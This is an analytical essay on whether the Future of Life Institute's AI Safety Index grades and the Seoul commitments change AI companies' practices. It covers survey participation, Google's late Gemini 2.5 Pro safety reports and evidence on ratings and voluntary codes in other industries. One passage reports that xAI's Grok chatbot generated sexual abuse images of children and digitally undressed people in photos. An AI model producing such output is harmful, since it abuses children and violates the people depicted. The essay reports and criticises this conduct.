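| Publish a whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Anthropic |
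| Publish a safety framework | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None |
| Answer FLI's survey | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Meta |
| Sign, or consider signing, the EU code | Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None |

Companies carried out two of the 17 requests. Chinese companies received 11 of the requests and carried out none, perhaps because they pay more attention to their own government's standards than to an American nonprofit's. The other companies carried out two of six.

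This count is a little harsh, because companies had only six months to act on the winter recommendations and may have privately considered signing the code. It also leaves out partial progress, such as Meta's additional testing. But FLI had described its summer recommendations as ways to improve a score "with relatively modest effort", so difficulty doesn't explain the low count.

In summer 2025, FLI made one much harder request of every company. It asked for a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling the human-level or superhuman AI that the company hoped to build. A year later, reviewers found no such plan from any company.

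### Why grades can change without conduct

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between winter 2025 and summer 2026, but its score changed too little to need explaining. Meta's grade rose from D to D+ and xAI's fell from D to F. Those changes were larger, but both companies also changed how much they told FLI.

Converted to points, Meta's published letter grades rose by 0.6 for information sharing, 0.4 for safety frameworks, and 0.3 each for risk assessment and governance, and fell by 0.6 for current harms. The biggest gain was in the domain where FLI counts survey participation, and this was the first edition for which Meta answered the survey. Its answers also gave reviewers evidence in other domains, including details of a whistleblowing policy that Meta had kept internal. By answering the survey, a company can raise its grade without changing its practices.

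Reviewers also saw a change in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI, which they dated to a reshuffle of the company's leadership. The new leaders could have decided both to answer FLI and to take the risks more seriously, in which case Meta's better grade would be due to the reshuffle rather than to its earlier poor grade.

xAI lost a full point for information sharing and another for governance, and 0.3 each for risk assessment and safety frameworks. The first loss fits its decision not to answer the survey. The second is harder to attribute to silence, because FLI still gave reviewers xAI's earlier answers about whistleblowing.

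OpenAI's grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+, but FLI wrote that the company now led that domain because of its broader tests and its work with outside testers.

A company's conduct can also get worse without lowering its grade. In 2026 reviewers cited reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual abuse images of children on a mass scale and digitally undressed people in photographs. xAI already had an F for current harms, so its grade there could not fall.

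### The letter to Google about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Some critics held a company to a particular promise instead of grading it as a whole. On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK released an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating its Seoul commitments. TIME reported that the signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. At Seoul, Google had pledged to "publicly report" what its systems could do and what risks it had found, and to explain whether and how outsiders, such as government institutes, took part in testing.

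The letter concerned a sequence of events that anyone could check:

- On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without detailed safety results. Within days it had offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.
- On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said that Google had already run safety tests and would publish them when the model went into full production.
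- On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published an eight-page model card (a summary of a model and its tests) with a brief section on safety.
- On 28 April it added a 17-page document with specific results. Google had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers without naming them.

The parliamentarians called this a "failure to honour" the commitments. They asked Google to set a timetable for future safety reports and to adopt a more sensible definition of deployment. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model, and that the institute had received it only after release.

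Google can fairly be criticised for publishing its report late, but a breach of its pledge is hard to prove. It did publish a report, and the parliamentarians' request for a timetable suggests that the pledge set no fixed number of days. Google's best defence was that the release was "experimental", but that is unconvincing for a product available to hundreds of millions of people. A report published five weeks after release can't help the public decide whether to use the model during those weeks.

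The complaint about outside testers is stronger. Google had promised to explain who was involved, but the phrase "third-party external testers" doesn't reveal whether they included a government institute. Google had earlier failed to answer a similar press question, and it supplied the names only when a journalist asked about the letter. The letter therefore made new information public, even though Google admitted no fault.

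OpenAI had also reported late, publishing the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, and xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, said the group chose Google because DeepMind is based in London. The letter therefore isn't evidence that Google behaved worse than its rivals, though that doesn't excuse Google's delay.

The letter can't have caused the fuller report of 28 April, which came out four months before it. The letter's effect on later reports is uncertain. Google DeepMind answered FLI's survey for the first time that October, including questions on outside testing before release, but FLI had its own reasons for asking. In 2026 reviewers found Google's model cards slightly less detailed than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and noted that the company had no formal audit. Its grade for risk assessment was C+ in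 both editions. These findings don't show whether Google began publishing safety reports sooner, because FLI has no separate indicator for the delay between a model's release and its safety report. Comparing those two dates for each Gemini model since August 2025 would show this.

### Ratings and voluntary codes in other industries

Researchers have studied whether ratings change companies' behaviour in industries where behaviour is easier to measure. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel, 2010) examined several hundred American companies whose environmental records had been rated by the agency KLD for socially responsible investors. It tracked the toxic emissions that the companies' plants reported to the US government. KLD expanded its coverage during the period, so many companies received a first rating for reasons unrelated to any change in their conduct.

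Companies with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did. The difference came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and those that could improve at low cost, so poor ratings seem to work best on such companies.

AI companies meet the first condition for some requests. Publishing an existing policy or answering 34 questions takes little effort, and those are the changes that best match FLI's requests. But nobody knows how to write a convincing plan for controlling superhuman AI. The second condition is only beginning to apply, as California and the EU introduce duties for developers.

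The Index grades don't follow the pattern that Chatterji and Toffel found. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, the five lowest-rated companies lost an average of 0.24 points, and only Meta improved. The top three lost an average of 0.04. The comparison is loose because FLI changed some indicators and its grades are opinions rather than physical quantities like emissions. Investors also used KLD's ratings to choose shares, and there is no comparable evidence that they use the Index.

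Voluntary codes have a less encouraging record. American chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1989, after the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required its members to adopt environmental and safety codes but did not punish those that fell short. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies before and after the programme began.

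King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to take part, and that members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. They concluded that an industry can't easily regulate itself without explicit sanctions, because a company can enjoy the reputation of a member without doing the work.

The Seoul commitments have the same weakness, since no one penalised Z.ai and Mistral for failing to publish their frameworks. FLI reported that companies without frameworks even received a slightly higher score for signing relevant commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". FLI could remove that advantage by giving companies credit only for promises they have kept.
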